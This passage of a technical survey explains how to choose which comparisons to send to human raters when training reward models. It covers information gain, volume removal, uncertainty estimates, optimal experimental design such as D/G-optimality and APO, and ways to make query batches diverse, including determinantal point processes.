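p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which equals the formula in the previous section, 1 − p² − (1 − p)².

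The three reward models are hypotheses that each start with a weight of 1. Any answer to A halves every weight, so the total falls from 3 to 1.5. If the rater picks the first output in B, the weights become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the total also falls to 1.5 and both queries remove half of the volume. After A, the three hypotheses are still equally likely, so nothing has been learned. After B, the third is nine times as likely as the first. Volume removal scores the two queries equally because it counts only the total weight lost, not which hypotheses lost it.

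Bıyık (2022) shows in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that, for two options, maximising the volume removal score amounts to maximising the smaller of p and 1 − p. The entropy of the average prediction also depends only on how close p is to 0.5, so the two scores rank all pairs in the same order. Volume removal uses a whole distribution of hypotheses, but it averages their predictions before computing the score.

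Bıyık and colleagues simulated four robot tasks and found that the model learned the reward faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four, with or without an "about equal" button. The two scores take about the same amount of computing, so there is little reason to prefer volume removal today. For these reasons, Bıyık and colleagues stopped using it in their batch methods.

### Where the different predictions come from

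Scoring by disagreement or information gain requires several plausible reward models, and the scores are only as good as the spread among those models. There are four common ways to get that spread.

**Separately trained ensembles.** The most direct way to estimate the reward model's uncertainty is to train it several times and measure how much the resulting models disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three models on its own random sample of the labelled comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each sample left out about 37% of the labels and repeated some others. Training and running K models takes about K times as much compute as one, so ensembles tend to be small. A small ensemble can easily miss a real disagreement. If half of all plausible reward models strongly favour one output and half strongly favour the other, three models will all favour the same output a quarter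 of the time, and the ensemble will wrongly show little uncertainty about that comparison.

**Dropout** takes less compute. It trains one network and then runs it repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its units each time. The variation in predictions between runs serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. But this variation depends partly on the share of units the developer chooses to switch off, which is unrelated to how much the model has learned from the labels. In the comparison by Shin and colleagues, selection by dropout disagreement did worse than random queries on four of the five tasks, and dropout with information gain did worse on all five.

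**Small heads on a frozen network.** For language models, developers often keep one large pretrained network fixed and train several small networks, called heads, on top of it. The large network turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features, and each head turns those features into a reward. The large network takes most of the compute, but it runs only once per answer, however many heads there are. Melikidze and colleagues used a related design called an epistemic neural network, which represents a distribution of reward functions. But the heads can disagree only about how to use the features. If the features don't record whether a tax answer cites a repealed law, every head will miss the error, and they may all agree on the wrong answer.

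**Bayesian posteriors.** A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and updates it after each label. Biyik and colleagues do this for robot rewards with a handful of feature weights. They randomly sample many sets of weights, drawing each set in proportion to how well it explains the raters' answers so far, and treat the samples as a large ensemble. This works well for a few weights but becomes impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters.

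A common compromise for language models is to be Bayesian only about a single linear layer on top of a frozen network. The uncertainty about an answer with features z is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is a matrix that adds up the feature differences of all the labelled comparisons, plus a small constant term. The uncertainty is large if z points in a direction that few labelled comparisons have covered. In the exact formula, each comparison counts more if its predicted outcome was close to 50%, which ties H to Fisher information, the basis of many statistical designs. Das and colleagues leave these weights out so that they can update H cheaply. Without the weights, u depends on which comparisons have been labelled but not on what the raters said, so choosing comparisons by u alone would be passive selection.

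Uncertainty estimates from any method mean little before there are any labels. The heads of an untrained ensemble disagree because they started from different random weights, so their disagreement is unrelated to what raters want. Shin and colleagues therefore began with 5 randomly chosen comparisons on the maze tasks and 50 on a running task before using any score.

A more avoidable error is to measure the spread of predicted rewards. Suppose one model gives two outputs rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10. Both predict a 73% preference for the first output, but their rewards for each output differ by ten points, which wrongly suggests high uncertainty about the comparison. Measuring the spread of predicted preferences, as in the examples above, avoids this, as does a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

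### Do language reward models know where they are wrong?

Gleave and Irving's failure with entropy might have been expected, since entropy can't separate A from B. But they also tried ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, which follows the predictions of one randomly chosen ensemble member. Neither did significantly better than random selection over five runs.

To find out why, they needed to know the true label noise, which real human answers don't reveal. So they built an artificial rater:

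1. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth.
2. They drew new labels at random from these probabilities.
3. They trained an ensemble on part of the newly labelled data.
4. For every test comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the true probability, and whether the members disagreed more where the error was larger.

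The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The models' overall probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time. The ensemble's probabilities were therefore a good guide to how often it would be wrong, but its disagreement didn't reliably identify which errors more labels would fix.

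Gleave and Irving blame the shared starting point. Every member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random last layer, and training on a few thousand labels didn't make the copies differ much. Staying close to the pretrained model lets each member learn from few labels, but it also makes the members agree even where none of them predicts well. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several language models separately, which would be very expensive. Their evidence comes from one task and from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that ensembles fail elsewhere.

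Newer methods for estimating uncertainty are more systematic and need less computation, but it is still unclear whether the estimates are good enough for choosing comparisons. In *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich compared four methods on language models: small heads, a Bayesian linear layer, dropout, and an ensemble of lightweight adapters that adjust every layer of the network. Each method gave every answer a range of plausible rewards. The researchers counted a prediction as confident if the two answers' ranges didn't overlap, and their ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

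The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small heads on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that froze the network did much better if it had already been tuned as a reward model, while the adapters and dropout worked better with a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

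These results are of limited use for choosing comparisons because the models in the study had trained on complete data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. An active method needs its estimates most when it has only a few hundred. The researchers also tested the estimates but not whether using them reduced the number of labels needed.

Results are more encouraging in robotics, where reward models are smaller and usually don't share a pretrained network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies Bayesian updating to neural networks. Tracking how the uncertainties in a million parameters relate to one another would take a trillion numbers, so the method first trains the network briefly, finds the few directions in which its parameters moved most, and tracks uncertainty only along those. With 100 directions, this takes 10,000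 numbers. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the estimate in a single step, without retraining on the old labels. The method can then sample any number of reward models and use them to compute the information gain.

On simulated control tasks, this method needed no more labels than four other Bayesian methods, ran much faster, and gave estimates that were at least as well calibrated. The resulting policies were competitive with those from the other methods but not clearly better. The savings in computation may not carry over to large language models, where the shared pretrained network is the main obstacle.

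| Score | What it responds to | What it ignores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Outputs with similar predicted rewards | Whether the cause is a tie or ignorance | One reward model |
| Entropy | Average prediction near 50% | Whether the cause is a tie or ignorance | One reward model |
| Disagreement (variance) | Spread of the predictions | How noisy the answer will be | Several models or heads |
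| Disagreement (votes) | A split over which output wins | Noise, and the size of the split | Several models or heads |
| Information gain | Spread of the predictions, relative to noise | Overconfidence in the models | Several models or heads |
| Volume removal | Average prediction near 50% | Which hypotheses the answer favours | Many sampled reward functions |

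## Choosing comparisons by statistical design

Statisticians have studied for over a century which measurements to take when each one takes time or money. In 1918, for example, Kirstine Smith worked out where to measure to fit polynomial curves accurately. Such work grew into the field of optimal experimental design, which now offers several rules for choosing comparisons. These rules select the set of comparisons that would estimate the reward model's parameters most precisely, rather than scoring the model's uncertainty about each answer.

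The mathematics is simplest for a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and only the weights, θ, are unknown. If z is the list of output A's features minus output B's, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is z·θ. Suppose the features are length, in hundreds of words, and the number of sources cited. Comparing a 300-word answer with a 100-word answer, each citing two sources, gives z = (2, 0), so the rater's choice can provide information about the weight on length but not the weight on sources.

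### How much one comparison teaches

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels can determine the weights. Each query contributes

p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

where p is the chance that A wins, and the contributions of separate queries add up. The first factor is the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at a tie, about 0.105 at a reward gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. For feature differences of the same size, it therefore takes about 14 comparisons at a gap of 4 to match a single tie. Shen and colleagues compare lopsided queries to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is.

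The second factor, z zᵀ, is a matrix that records which weights the comparison tests. It grows with the square of the feature difference, so very similar outputs also teach little. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the reward gap equals the feature difference, and the two factors multiply out like this:

| Feature difference | Slope | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
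| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The best gap is about 2.4, where the rater picks the better output 92% of the time. A rule that selects for predictions near 50% would pick two identical outputs here, as volume removal would.

With several features, a comparison can combine a large feature difference with a small reward gap. Suppose the current model assigns the same reward to one extra source as to 100 extra words. It predicts a tie between a 900-word answer with no sources and a 100-word answer with eight. The rater's choice is very informative because even a small error in the relative value of words and sources would break the tie.

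### D-optimality and G-optimality

With enough labels, the covariance matrix of the errors in the fitted weights is close to the inverse of the total information matrix. The plausible weights fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two features. D-optimality means choosing queries that minimise the volume of this region, which is the same as maximising the determinant of the information matrix.

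A G-optimal design minimizes the largest standard error among the predicted reward gaps in the pool. When H is the information matrix, the uncertainty formula from the previous section, √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), gives the standard error of each predicted gap.

Suppose a developer has six labels to divide between two kinds of comparison, one with a length difference of 100 words and the other with a difference of one source, and all of them are close to ties:

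| Labels for length and sources | Determinant | Standard error, length | Standard error, sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0 | 0.82 | Unlimited |
| 5 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Both criteria favour the even split. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria agree in general, provided that the labels can be divided in any proportions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) restates the theorem, which also shows that a D-optimal design limits the largest prediction variance to a value determined by d, the number of features. If all the comparisons are near ties, the largest standard error after n labels is √(4d/n).

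By this formula, even the best design needs 16 labels per feature to bring the largest standard error down to half a point of reward. A small reward model with 64 features would need about 1,000 labels. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which represents each answer with 4,096 numbers according to Liu and colleagues, would need about 65,000. Practical methods use fewer labels by assuming in advance that most weights are small, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H.

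For a single query, D-optimality nearly coincides with the information gain described in the previous section. Adding a query multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀ H⁻¹ z

and when the last term is small, it is proportional to the information gain. The two approaches to uncertainty therefore rank single queries in much the same order. The determinant can also score a whole batch, since it grows little when the queries all test the same weights. Determinantal point processes use this property to draw varied batches at random.

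### The best design depends on the unknown rewards

To calculate the slopes, a developer has to know the reward gaps, which the labels are collected to estimate. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, worked out how the D-optimal design depends on the rewards when there are four outputs with one unknown reward each. If all four rewards are equal, the design divides the labels evenly among the six possible pairs, as uniform sampling does on average. As the rewards move apart, the design drops one pair after another. In one example, when the rewards are about 0, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.6, only three pairs are left, each output against the next one in the ranking.

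Even when the gaps become extremely large, the even split needs only twice as many labels as the best design in this example, because half of its labels still go to the three useful pairs. The difference could be greater with more answers. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, of which only 29 are neighbours in the ranking, so by the same arithmetic the even split would need fifteen times as many labels. However, this requires a large gap between every answer and the next, and a developer who already knew the ranking would have much less need for labels.

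Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to estimate the rewards roughly, then choosing a design that suits those estimates. Active methods do something similar when they recalculate the slopes after each batch. Alternatively, a developer can assume that both options in every comparison have equal rewards. *Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that the Bradley-Terry information matrix then simplifies to that of an ordinary linear model. Every slope is 0.25, so the developer can work out the whole design before any rater answers, which makes the selection passive.

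### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues built a method called Active Preference Optimization (APO) around the largest standard error. Its theoretical version chooses one query at a time:

1. Fit the weights to all the labels collected so far.
2. For each prompt, find the two answers whose predicted reward gap has the largest standard error.
3. Among all the prompts, choose the one where this standard error is largest, and send its pair to a rater.
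4. Update H with the new query and repeat.

Suppose 400 labels have tested the weight on length and only four have tested the weight on tone. For a one-unit difference near a tie, the standard errors are 0.1 and 1 respectively, so APO selects a comparison that tests tone. At the end, it averages the fitted weights from all the rounds, and the policy picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

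APO's guarantee follows from always selecting the most uncertain pair for raters to compare. The policy picks a worse answer only if the model's estimate of the gap between that answer and the best one is wrong. The likely size of this error is proportional to the pair's standard error, which is no larger than that of the pair APO selected. Each label also reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tests, so the standard errors can't stay large for long. Das and colleagues prove that the worst reward gap, over all prompts, shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. Uniform sampling has no such guarantee, as their example of one odd prompt among 1,000 shows.

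The bound is looser when some comparisons are very lopsided, because it grows with the square root of κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope. Raising the largest possible reward gap from 4 to 8 raises √κ from about 7.5 to about 55. The earlier bound by Mehta and colleagues grows with κ itself. Their method also picks the second answer at random, and Das and colleagues object that that answer will often be so much worse than the first that the rater's choice reveals little.

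In their experiments, Das and colleagues used the simplified H without the slopes and sent the top-scoring queries in batches, updating H only after each batch. With fixed features, this practical version of APO is passive, so any advantage over uniform sampling comes from covering the features well rather than from using earlier answers to choose later queries.

That advantage was large on a task in which GPT-2, a small language model, had to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences for a pool of 5,000 pairs. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the pairs (about 250) chosen by APO than on a random 40% (about 2,000). A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, beat one trained with a random 40% in 60% of comparisons. But this preference was unusually easy to learn, because the labels depended only on sentiment and the more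 positive text always won.

APO also won 60% of comparisons against uniform sampling on conversations from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. To show the value of careful selection, Das and colleagues had made this training set harder by scoring the pairs with another reward model and raising the share of close calls from about 43% to 56%. The result is weaker evidence of APO's advantage on unadjusted pools.

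### Asking only where the winner is unclear

Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimality consider only how uncertain a predicted gap is, and not whether the winner is already clear. Suppose the model has these confidence intervals for four reward gaps:

| Query | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Interval | Zhao and Jun's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
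| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 |

APO would choose A, which has the widest interval, but that whole interval is above zero, so it is already clear which output raters prefer. Choosing the smallest estimated gap would select C, which is so close to a tie that the order hardly matters. Zhao and Jun's rule picks D because it scores each query by the margin of error minus the absolute estimated gap. This score is positive only if the interval includes zero, and it measures how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero.

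To show how much this can save, they consider d comparisons that each test a separate weight. All the reward gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The error in an estimated gap shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so settling the winner takes a number of labels proportional to 1/gap². A G-optimal rule divides its labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets as many as the hardest one needs. The totals, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

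- d/ε² for the G-optimal rule
- d + 1/ε² for Zhao and Jun's rule.

With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels against 200.

The saving is this large because only one comparison is hard. If half of the hundred gaps were 0.1, Zhao and Jun's rule would need about 5,050 labels, roughly half as many as the G-optimal rule. If all of them were 0.1, both rules would need about 10,000. Real comparisons also share features, so a label on one gives information about others.

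A developer may not need to know the order of two nearly equal outputs. Zhao and Jun's theory requires the model to rank every pair correctly and assumes that there are no exact ties. If a pair is exactly tied, its interval will normally keep including zero however many labels it gets, so once the other pairs are settled, the rule will use the rest of the labeling budget on ties. By Das and colleagues' measure, picking the worse of two answers that differ by 0.01 counts as an error of only 0.01. Zhao and Jun's rule therefore makes most sense when a full ranking matters, and a developer could limit the waste by ignoring a pair once its whole interval is close to zero.

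Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds, dropping each comparison once its winner is clear. If no reward gap exceeds 2, the main term in the number of labels it needs is at most about 1.2 times a theoretical minimum, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For gaps of up to 4, the factor is about 7. However, the proof relies on a confidence formula that is valid only if earlier answers haven't influenced the choice of queries. The algorithm therefore has to send all the queries from its main rounds to raters again and fit the final model to the new answers. In their experiments, they skipped this step and used all the labels.

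Zhao and Jun tested the simpler scoring rule on Anthropic's data, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They sent queries in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than uniform sampling, smallest-margin selection, APO, a D-optimal rule and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pool in random order and takes the first pair whose winner is still unclear. The D-optimal rule did well early on but improved little towards the end. Smallest-margin selection improved slowly at first but eventually almost caught up with Zhao and Jun's rule.

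This pattern makes sense because the estimated gaps are unreliable at the start, so it helps to cover the features broadly. Later, most remaining errors are in close comparisons, and a design that gives little weight to the estimated gaps keeps using labels on pairs whose winner is clear. Zhao and Jun's score combines the two approaches, because the margin of error dominates while labels are few and the estimated gap matters more as the intervals shrink.

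In a more practical test, each reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured Zhao and Jun's rule over all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, but the advantage over the D-optimal rule was fairly small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The 50 runs differed only in how the data were split. Each pair kept the same recorded label throughout, so the runs don't measure how the methods' results would vary if raters answered the same questions again.

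Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm that works in rounds on artificial data with 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones. The hard ones all tested the same combination of features. Smallest-margin selection used most of its labels on them, learned little about the other features and did much worse than every other method. But the budgets were about 10,000 and 20,000 labels for only 100 comparisons, so raters would have to label each comparison 100 to 200 times on average. They measured success by the share of comparisons whose interval excluded zero, which is the quantity the algorithm is designed to increase.

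### Varied features and moderate reward gaps

Shen and colleagues kept the slopes in the D-optimal score and applied it to larger reward models. In *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, they argue that a good set of comparisons covers a wide range of features while keeping the reward gaps moderate. The determinant is larger for sets that do both. A variant called past-aware D-optimality adds the information from earlier labels before calculating the determinant, so that a new batch doesn't test the same weights again.

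Their reward model passes a language model's representation of each answer through a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, and the method uses the last hidden layer as the features. Checking every possible batch would be impossible, so Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch. They start with the whole pool, calculate how quickly the determinant would fall as each query's weight is reduced, and take the queries with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores the queries separately, so two near-duplicates can both get into the batch.

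The experiments covered eight selection methods, three language models and the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data, with five runs each. A large reward model stood in for the raters. The two D-optimal methods ranked answers more accurately than the other six and varied less from run to run. They also did better as batches got smaller, down to 125 queries, the smallest size tested. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

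One of the six weaker methods used the same determinant without the slopes. This comparison isolates the effect of the estimated reward gaps, and it suggests that Das and colleagues gave up some accuracy when they dropped the slopes to save computation. The D-optimal methods also outperformed entropy sampling, whereas in Zhao and Jun's test the D-optimal rule did worse than smallest-margin selection, which is equivalent to entropy sampling. The results differ possibly because Shen and colleagues retrained the whole small network after each batch, so their features adapted to the labels, while Zhao and Jun's were frozen.

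Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. A rater might see a recipe and an explanation of inflation, and decide which better answers its own question. With 500 prompts and ten answers to each, there are 22,500 pairs within prompts but about 12.5 million pairs overall, which gives the design a much wider choice of feature differences. Cross-prompt comparisons made labelling more efficient in most cases, with the largest gains for entropy sampling.

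These cross-prompt comparisons make sense only if one reward scale covers all prompts. A reward model can label them easily because it scores every answer, but people may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of inflation. If their judgments are much noisier, the gain could disappear. Shen and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are most plausible when the prompts are similar, for example when one is a light rewording of the other.

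### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the features are good enough and that their weights are the only unknowns. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a well-trained language model, and suspect it works because the reward is already close to a weighted sum of that model's features. As with small heads on a frozen network, the uncertainty estimates do not account for anything raters care about that the features leave out.

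Training the whole language model as a reward model also changes the features at every refit, so the information matrix calculated for the old features no longer applies. Recalculating the matrix takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a model with billions of parameters, and the new matrix still leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models. Zhao and Jun kept the features fixed by freezing the language model, so their results may not carry over to reward models whose features change during training.

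The designs also assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. If raters instead answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information from comparing two equally good outputs falls only from 0.25 to about 0.20, but at a gap of 4 it falls from 0.018 to 0.004. When the better output loses a comparison with that gap, the most likely explanation is a random answer. A design that ignores random answers will therefore overestimate the information in lopsided comparisons, especially those with large feature differences.

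A design can even hide the evidence that its model is wrong. Suppose raters like answers of about 500 words and dislike very short and very long ones, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Before any labels arrive, the most informative comparison seems to be the shortest answer against the longest. Raters find both equally bad and split evenly, so the fitted weight on length stays near zero. The model still predicts a tie for this pair, and the design keeps selecting it. Uniform sampling would also pair some 500-word answers with 1,000-word ones, and raters would consistently prefer the 500-word answers. The model couldn't explain both this preference and the even split, but a developer could see the pattern in the labels and add a better feature. So it is sensible to choose some queries in every batch at random, even when a statistical design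 chooses the rest.

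## Making a batch diverse

Greedy top-k, the obvious way to fill a batch of k queries, sends raters the k highest-scoring candidates. It would work well if each query's value didn't depend on the rest of the batch, but it tends to pick redundant queries because similar queries get similar scores. If a comparison of two tax answers ranks first, slightly reworded versions of it will probably come next, and once a rater has judged one of these comparisons, the others are largely redundant.

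### How one answer devalues the next

Suppose three reward models are equally likely to be right, and they predict these chances of the first output winning:

| Query | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 bits |
| Reworded tax question | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 bits |
| Recipe question | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 bits |

Greedy top-k would fill a batch of two with both tax questions. But the answer to one of them already shifts the weight between models 1 and 3. Asking the other then mostly averages out some of the rater's noise, which adds only 0.22 bits, and a third version would add 0.16. The recipe question still adds 0.25 bits, because it tests model 2 against the other models, and the tax answer leaves model 2's weight at one third. The better batch is therefore one tax question and the recipe question.

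A developer could in theory score whole batches by the information in all their answers together, as BatchBALD, a general active-learning method, does. But ten queries have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and Biyik and colleagues calculate that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from 200. BatchBALD adds queries one at a time to avoid searching every batch, but Melo and colleagues still consider it too computationally demanding for language models. Most practical methods instead treat similarity between queries as a sign of redundancy, which takes less computation.

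Real top-k batches can be very repetitive. When Melo and colleagues used information gain to pick batches of 320 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, a typical batch covered only about 220 different posts, and the first batch sometimes included the same post more than ten times. In tests of *SPROUT* (2026), a method for choosing training prompts for image generators, top-k selection also picked far fewer distinct prompts per batch than a randomised rule using the same predictions.

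### Ways to spread a batch out

The remedies are easiest to compare on a small pool. Here, six candidates lie along a line, the distance between two candidates shows how different they are, and the batch has room for two:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Greedy top-k picks D and E, which are close neighbours. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed three alternatives for robot learning that all start from a shortlist of high-scoring queries.

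Medoid selection groups the shortlist into as many clusters as there are queries in the batch. From each cluster it takes the medoid, the query with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. Here the clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, so the batch is B and E. A cluster's average can't be used instead, because there may be no pair of robot movements at that point.

A medoid might not have a high score. *AMPO* (2025), a method for choosing bad answers to train a language model against, takes the worst-rated answer from each cluster instead of the central one. The equivalent here is to take the highest-scoring query from each cluster, which gives C and E.

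Boundary medoid selection keeps only the shortlisted queries on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points, and then clusters them as before. On a line, the convex hull's boundary is the two endpoints, so the batch is A and F. They are as far apart as possible, but they have the two lowest scores.

Successive elimination uses the scores to decide which of two similar queries to keep:

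1. Find the two closest queries still on the shortlist.
2. Drop the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until only k queries are left.

In the example, the method removes D first because it is next to E and scores lower. It then removes B, F and A, which leaves C and E.

The highest-scoring query always survives this process. Bıyık and Sadigh used that fact to prove that, under idealised assumptions, batches of ten remove at least 95% of the volume that the best one-at-a-time strategy would remove, but may need about 30 times as many queries. The proof assumes that the other nine queries in each batch contribute nothing, so greedy top-k has the same guarantee and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a diverse batch.

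K-centre selection aims for coverage and ignores the scores. It looks for the k queries that minimise the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen query. The usual shortcut starts with one query and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far. Starting from E, it adds A. A developer can count queries labelled in earlier batches as already chosen, so that the new ones fill the gaps. In general active learning, k-centre selection is a common form of core-set selection, which looks for a small sample that represents the whole pool.

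*Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) points out that k-centre selection, which always takes the farthest candidate, often picks outliers. A garbled answer is likely to be selected because it is unlike anything else in the pool.

Hybrid methods filter candidates by uncertainty, then choose a spread-out batch from those that remain. If the filter keeps the four highest-scoring candidates, B, C, D and E, k-centre selection starting from E adds B. A stricter filter that kept only two candidates would again produce a batch of D and E. A softer hybrid weights the distances by score, so the more valuable of two similar queries is more likely to be chosen. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used this version to find varied questions on which language models behaved differently.

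Randomised top-k draws queries at random, with higher-scoring queries more likely to be drawn. PowerBALD, for instance, makes the probability proportional to the information gain raised to some power. With a power of 8, a query that scores 0.7 is about a seventeenth as likely to be drawn as one that scores 1. The method is simple and uses no distance measure, so a bad one can't affect it. But if 90 of the 100 best candidates are near-copies of each other, most of the batch will still be near-copies.

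### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over batches that favours queries with high scores and low similarity. Biyik and colleagues measure the similarity of two queries as

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. They then build a matrix with an entry for every pair of queries, equal to the score of one query times their similarity times the score of the other. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to its members. For a batch of two, the determinant works out as

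score₁² × score₂² × (1 − similarity²)

Suppose queries 1 and 2 both score 1 and have a similarity of 0.95, while query 3 scores 0.7 but has a similarity of 0.1 to query 1.

| Batch | Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.9025) | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 × 0.49 × (1 − 0.01) | 0.49 |

The DPP favours query 3 over query 2 by almost five to one, even though query 3's score is 30% lower. It would still favour query 3 at any query 3 score above about 0.31.

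Geometrically, each query is an arrow whose length is its score, and similar queries point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that two arrows span, or of the corresponding volume if there are more than two. It is therefore large only when the arrows are long and point in different directions. D-optimality favors spread-out queries for the same reason.

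Two settings control the balance between scores and diversity. Raising every score to a power before building the matrix gives the scores more weight. With a power of 4, query 3's score shrinks from 0.7 to 0.24, its determinant with query 1 falls to 0.06, and the near-copy is chosen instead. The other setting, σ, determines how close two queries must be to count as similar. If σ is tiny, no two queries count as similar and the DPP behaves like greedy top-k.

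A DPP can draw batches at random, but Biyik and colleagues look for the most probable batch, which is faster to approximate. Finding it exactly is intractable, so they start with the highest-scoring query and repeatedly add the query that makes the determinant largest. In the six-candidate example with σ = 3, this gives E and then C, the same batch as successive elimination.

### What counts as similar

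Every method here except greedy and randomised top-k depends on a distance between queries. These methods let in near-copies when the distance between equivalent queries is too large, and discard useful queries when the distance between different ones is too small.

The distance between two comparisons should depend on how the outputs within each one differ. Comparing a 300-word answer with a 100-word one tests nearly the same thing as comparing an 800-word answer with a 600-word one, even though the four answers may look quite different. Biyik and colleagues therefore subtract one output's features from the other's in each pair, then measure the distance between the results. In their robot tasks, the features are a few hand-picked quantities such as speed and distance from an obstacle.

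Even this distance can treat the same question as two different ones, because swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the feature difference. A length difference of +2 and one of −2 are then four units apart, and a method that looks for spread may pick both. Lee and colleagues noticed the problem while building B-Pref, but expected it to matter little because the same two clips will rarely turn up in both orders. However, different clips can also amount to the same question in reverse. A simple fix is to measure the distance for both orders and use the smaller one.

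B-Pref used a cruder distance. For each pair of clips, it joined the raw states from every step into one long list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between lists. If a robot takes the same stride slightly later in one clip than in another, its joint positions differ at almost every step, so the clips look far apart even though a rater would judge them alike.

With language models, the distance usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) stresses that k-centre selection depends heavily on the quality of the embedding. If an embedding mostly reflects topic, for example, a batch can cover a hundred topics even though every comparison in it tests raters' preference for politeness.

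The embedding can be based on something other than the text. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), which is about choosing test questions for language models, tries k-centre selection both with text embeddings and with embeddings learned from how a set of models performed on each question. With the learned embeddings, two questions about unrelated subjects can be close together if the same models tend to fail both.

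### Tests on simulated robots

Bıyık and Sadigh scored 500,000 candidate pairs by volume removal, shortlisted the best 200, and picked ten of those. They first tested the methods ten times on an artificial system with a noisy simulated rater. From worst to best, the batch methods were greedy top-k, medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination. All three diverse methods were significantly better than greedy top-k, but most of the differences among the three were less certain. On five robot and game tasks, the ranking was often unclear, though successive elimination was best on two.

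Choosing queries one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per query on those five tasks, while the batch methods took four to six seconds. One-at-a-time selection also learned the most per query on the artificial system, as expected, but it did worse than the batch methods on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket.

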